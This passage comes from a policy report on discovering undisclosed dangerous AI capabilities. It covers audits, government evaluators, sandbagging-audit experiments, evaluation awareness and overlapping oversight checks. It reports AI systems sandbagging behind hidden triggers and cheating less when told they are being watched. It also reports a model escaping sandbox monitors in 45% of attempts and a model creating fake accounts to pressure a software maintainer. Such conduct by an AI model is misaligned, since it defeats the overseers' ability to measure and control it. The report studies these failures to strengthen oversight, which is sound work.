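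Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. Accurate reports gave them a reason to clean up because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. But a state could copy most of them for AI. New York already charges large developers for the running costs of its new office. A similar charge could pay for audits, with the state assigning the auditors and a second team repeating a random sample of their tests. Brundage and colleagues would require funding from a source other than the audited company at AAL-3, but not at the two lower levels.

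This would be harder than in Gujarat for two reasons. A chimney emits a definite amount of dust, but two honest teams may get different results from the same model if one is better at drawing out its abilities, so a mismatch would be weaker evidence of a false report. The Gujarat auditors also knew which pollutants to measure. The reform made them report those honestly, but it would not have revealed a pollutant missing from their list.

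### Governments as evaluators

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without an invitation from the developer when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

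The power to investigate risks is more useful for finding unknown dangers. European evaluators could test the model on water-treatment software even if the company had kept every promise in its framework. But someone must still think of running that test, and the AI Office needs people who can run it well. METR, which works with most of the leading developers, also gives the office technical help.

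The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government can build the expertise to test AI models, but it tests by agreement with developers. In the United States, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but the pledge is not legally binding. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

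Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

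The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports partly answer this. METR published several unwelcome conclusions even though Anthropic could have ended the arrangement, which suggests that METR was not simply protecting its access. But Gyges is right about authority, since METR could not make Anthropic publish the redacted evidence or delay a model, and a less scrupulous company could replace it with a friendlier evaluator. Authority isn't enough either. The SEC examined Madoff repeatedly but never checked his trades with a third party.

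### Secrets, security and too few evaluators

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Evaluators who hold secrets become targets for thieves, and METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

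Outside testing can also cause harm directly. All four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed happened in tests built by the same outside partner. A misconfiguration gave the models internet access, although they had been told they were in a simulation without it. In the British tests, the institute had deliberately turned on internet access, but it no longer does so as standard practice.

Having evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment can reduce these risks, because the most sensitive material never leaves the building. Anthropic has done this for six METR employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But the company may then be able to watch what the evaluators are doing, so Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments in which the company cannot observe or influence the tests.

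Confidentiality is harder to solve, because information that would help a competitor may also be the best evidence of a danger. Anthropic argues that evaluators can see what the public cannot and publish their reasoned conclusions. The eleven-week assessment tested that approach, and the public received a verdict but little of the evidence. Sending the unredacted report to a regulator would help, since officials could judge whether a redaction protects a trade secret or only spares the company embarrassment. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive such reports and could also inspect the audit.

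The shortage of evaluators may take longest to fix. METR appears throughout the evidence from 2026 because few other groups can do this work, and one mistaken assumption by METR could affect judgements about several developers. Anthropic has also engaged the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. If Illinois's audits begin in 2028 before enough specialists exist, developers may hire firms that can check paperwork but can't judge the quality of a test.

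## Which mechanism would catch an undisclosed dangerous capability?

Which mechanism is most likely to reveal a dangerous capability depends largely on why the capability is still hidden. The developer may know about it and stay silent, or may never have tested for it. The model may have done worse in the tests than it could have. Or the developer may use the model only inside the company, where customers and independent researchers can't try it. Outside evaluators can run tests that the developer never thought of, but a junior employee may already know about the capability the evaluators are looking for.

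### The developer knows and stays silent

In the earlier example, a company's biologists found that its new model could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. This section assumes that about 20 people have seen the result and that the managers decide not to publish it.

The result of a test for a dangerous capability belongs in the published summary of the company's risk assessment, but managers who want to hide it will leave it out, and the summary will look complete. The company's safety framework won't contain the result, but it may contain a promise to run the test. A reader who finds the promise and no matching result knows what to ask about. The Midas Project noticed OpenAI's missing loss-of-control tiers this way.

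An incident report would come only after a disaster, and someone would first have to connect the outbreak with the model.

Any of the 20 people could reveal the result before anyone was hurt. Without passing on anything dangerous, they could tell the Attorney General that the test exists and where the company keeps the result, which would give officials something specific to demand. Outside evaluators could find the result in the company's records, or switch off the model's filters and repeat the test. Repeating it takes more skill, but it works even if someone has deleted the records.

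### Nobody has run the test

If a company has never tested its model on the control software of water-treatment plants, there is no result for anyone to publish or leak. A duty to disclose bad results also gives the company a reason not to run such tests.

The company's documents can still help if they list the tests it ran. A security researcher who sees that the list covers office networks but not industrial controls could try the missing test on the public version of the model, although the model's filters might block the attempt. An employee could also report the gap. Otherwise the first evidence might be an attack that shuts down a plant. The plant's operators would probably report the attack to the police, but they might never learn that a model had helped.

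Of the five mechanisms, only third-party access is designed to let someone produce the missing result before harm occurs. It works best if evaluators can choose their own tests and watch for behavior they did not plan to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) observed such behavior when Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its hacking test. AISI (2026) reports that, in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though the attempt did no real-world harm.

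### The model performs below its ability

A developer can test for the right danger and still get a misleadingly low score, sometimes simply because the version it tests is weaker than the one it shares with users. According to Epoch AI, some early comparisons of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used an internal version that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic later gave to selected partners was much stronger, so people who read the early comparisons underestimated it.

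A more worrying reason is *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A dishonest developer could train a model to do this, and careless training could have much the same effect.

The developer could then publish an honest risk assessment with a wrong conclusion. Its framework would help only if the framework committed the developer to testing methods that draw out a model's full ability. An engineer might notice the model doing something in everyday work that it had failed to do in the test, and could warn a regulator before anyone was harmed. An incident report might expose the ability, but usually only after someone had been hurt.

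It is less clear whether outside evaluators could tell that a model was deliberately underperforming. Researchers can study this by planting a fault in a model, so that they know the right answer. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) used this approach to compare teams with different access to a model. Taylor, Black and colleagues then adapted it at AISI in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025).

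One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of the models sandbagged by underperforming on at least one test unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The trigger let the team prove that the ability was there. The other three models did not sandbag, though the team had given two of them harmless quirks that might look suspicious. A second team of the same size had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had trained them.

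In the first round, the investigators had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity, but they could not train the models. They judged one of the five models correctly. They accused all three honest models of sandbagging and cleared one of the sandbaggers, which they named as the only model fit for use.

In the second round, they had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 correct answers. They caught the sandbagger they had earlier cleared and stopped suspecting one honest model. But they also lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagger, so their score rose only to two out of five, below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

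That score understates the value of training the models. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. The investigators ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks, where it would probably have exposed the second sandbagger. But honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

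A regulator may not need that proof, because a model that can carry out an attack after seeing one example has the ability, whatever the reason for its earlier score. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even though it does not reliably detect sandbagging.

One practical obstacle is that someone has to supply a correct answer. The researchers took theirs from a stronger model, but evaluators of the strongest model available would have to write their own, which could be difficult or dangerous if the task were designing a weapon. They would also need permission to train the model, and none of the three state laws entitles them to it.

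The experiment was also too small to establish a detection rate, since it involved one team of investigators and ten models, five of them in a practice round. The researchers had trained the sandbaggers directly, as a dishonest developer might. A model that had worked out its own reasons to underperform might be easier to catch if it wrote them down, or harder if it adapted to the investigators' methods.

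### Later searches for planted behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise with 56 models. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the model not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model with different sets of tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

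The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for reading or altering the model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools, and one cut the success rate to 22.3%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on some models, but its advantage largely disappeared on the most resistant ones.

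These rates are probably too optimistic for a real investigation, because there was something to find in every model and the study did not penalize the agent for false accusations. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger agent might do better. The study also examined models' tendencies rather than their capabilities.

The two experiments gave different results on the value of looking inside a model. In the British one, classifiers that read internal activity gave better evidence of sandbagging than the transcripts did, although harmless quirks also triggered them. In AuditBench, asking varied questions worked better than looking inside the model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews later research and notes that such classifiers perform differently from model to model and struggle with kinds of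 deception they were not built for. Evaluators might therefore be unable to interpret a model's internals even if a law guaranteed them access.

Another approach comes from psychologists who test whether a patient is faking memory loss. On a test with two options per question, someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing. A patient who gets far fewer right must know the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models instructed to do badly. The models tended to favour particular positions in the list of options rather than avoid the right answers, so a score below chance was not a dependable warning sign. The paper calls methods for detecting sandbagging "underdeveloped".

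### What a model's awareness of tests implies

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

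The 96% does not mean that the model hid something in 96% of runs, since a model can consider that it might be in a test and dismiss the idea, or believe it and behave as it otherwise would. Unlike a capability test, an alignment evaluation also examines what a model chooses to do rather than what it can do, so a model that behaves better when it suspects a test has not necessarily concealed an ability.

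Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings and restrictions in safety tests with their responses in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better in tests than on the road. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

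A small experiment on another model found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered a single artificial task, and peralice called the work very tentative.

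In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal activity linking the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimated how those choices differed from what the model would have done without that awareness. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether to trust the audit slightly less or much less.

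For capability tests, a model's awareness that it is being tested weakens only reassuring results. A model that succeeds at a hacking task has the ability, whether or not it suspected a test. A failure is harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test finds it 90% of the time when the model tries its best. If the model fails, the chance drops to about 2.4%. But if a capable model would sandbag 30% of the time, the test finds the ability only 63% of the time, and a failure leaves the chance at about 8.5%. The 96% figure is a reason to measure the sandbagging rate, and to give less weight to low scores until someone has, but it doesn't show whether that rate is closer to 1%, 30% or 60%.

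### The model never leaves the company

When a developer uses a model only internally, California requires only the confidential summary of any risk assessment, not a public report. Companies can choose to publish more. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and internal use, and lists as one of its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

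Testing a model before use may not give even the company enough warning. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use of it as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The think tank argues that companies should therefore rely more on introducing models in stages and monitoring them live than on testing them beforehand.

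People who work with the model every day or watch its monitoring are well placed to raise an alarm, and they can do so before any harm occurs if the monitoring works. AISI tested a monitor that saw a model's actions but not its written reasoning. In the most weakly protected of the simulated sandboxes, a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

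Outside evaluators can help if they have access to internal models. If the company does not invite them, they would need legal authority, and it is unclear whether the European Commission could use its powers on a model that the company has never put on the market.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had separately used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

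The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not publicly name the affected algorithms or the models, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks.

A few months earlier, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named two algorithms that Mythos Preview had helped to attack and described both attacks. Secrecy was less necessary in that case because neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details put nobody at risk.

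The public has little information about December's case, in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found encryption flaws. On 2 December, three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

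No AI transparency law clearly required the companies to report what they had found. California's transparency report is due when a model is released, and these models had not been released. Under California's law, a discovery in a test that injures nobody is not a critical safety incident unless the model also deceived its developer. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and the deadlines in the EU's code of practice apply to breaches and harm that have already occurred.

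California's confidential summary of risks from internal use comes closest. If either company had assessed whether internal use of its model could contribute to a catastrophic cyberattack, it would have to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of that assessment. But the summary could arrive months later, and it would be odd for a state emergency office to be the first to learn of a flaw in encryption used worldwide. The joint statement mentions no legal duty, although the companies may have obligations to the government that outsiders cannot see.

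The companies discovered the danger through their own tests, and people who could act learned of it because the companies chose to disclose it. If one company had kept quiet, officials would at least have learned from the other's report that such models could find weaknesses of this kind. If both had kept quiet, the government would probably have had to rely on an employee or on an evaluator already inside one of the companies.

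### Routes to discovery, before and after harm

| | Developer knows and is silent | Nobody has tested | Model underperformed in tests | Model used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Before harm, indirectly: readers notice a promised test with no result | Before harm, indirectly: readers notice a gap in the planned tests | Unlikely: it describes methods, not results | Unlikely: it describes precautions, not particular models |
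| **Risk assessment** | Unlikely: managers leave the result out | Unlikely: there is no result, though a list of tests may show the gap | Unlikely: the conclusion is honest but wrong | Before harm, to state officials only, if the developer made an assessment |
| **Incident reports** | After harm, if someone traces it to the model | After harm, if someone traces it to the model | After harm, or earlier if the model's deception materially raised catastrophic risk | After harm, or earlier if the model's deception materially raised catastrophic risk |
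| **Whistleblower channels** | Before harm: someone has seen the result | Before harm, but they reveal only the gap | Before harm, if staff see the model do better in real work | Before harm: staff use and monitor the model |
| **Third-party access** | Before harm: evaluators read the records or repeat the test | Before harm, if evaluators choose their own tests | Before harm, most likely if evaluators can train the model | Before harm, if access covers internal models |

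### Why several weak mechanisms may not add up

A state with all five mechanisms in the table might catch most hidden capabilities if the mechanisms fail for different reasons, because one could then succeed where another failed.

Suppose that, of 100 hypothetical cases in which a developer hides a dangerous capability, incident reports would reveal 5, risk assessments 10, whistleblowers 30 and outside evaluators 40. If the four work independently, the chance that all of them miss a case is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.60, or about 36%. Together they would reveal about 64 of the 100.

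Now suppose that all four mechanisms rely on the same company records, and that the records show the danger in only 40 of the 100 cases. In the other 60, nobody saved the test result, or someone altered it. The evaluators read the records carefully and find all 40. The other three mechanisms reveal only cases among those 40, so the total is 40 instead of 64. Studying each mechanism separately would still give rates of 5%, 10%, 30% and 40%.

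This changes which improvements are worth paying for. If better legal protection raised the whistleblowers' figure from 30 to 40, but they still knew only what was in the records, the total would not change. If the state instead paid a team to test models directly, and the team had only a 20% chance of finding each danger, whatever the records contained, it would find 12 of the 60 cases that everyone else had missed and raise the total to 52.

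Real mechanisms probably fall between these extremes. Employees can remember things that nobody wrote down and tell evaluators exactly where to look, so tips and evaluations are more effective together than apart. But some checks share a source. An error in the evidence behind Anthropic's risk report, for example, could have misled both the company and Jurkovic and colleagues, who relied on that report alone.

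Shared tools can cause the same problem as shared records. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins, a first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. If Claude tended to miss some kinds of misbehaviour by Claude models, an outside evaluator who used Claude to read the same transcripts could miss them too. Using a different developer's model, or having people read a random sample, would make the check more independent.
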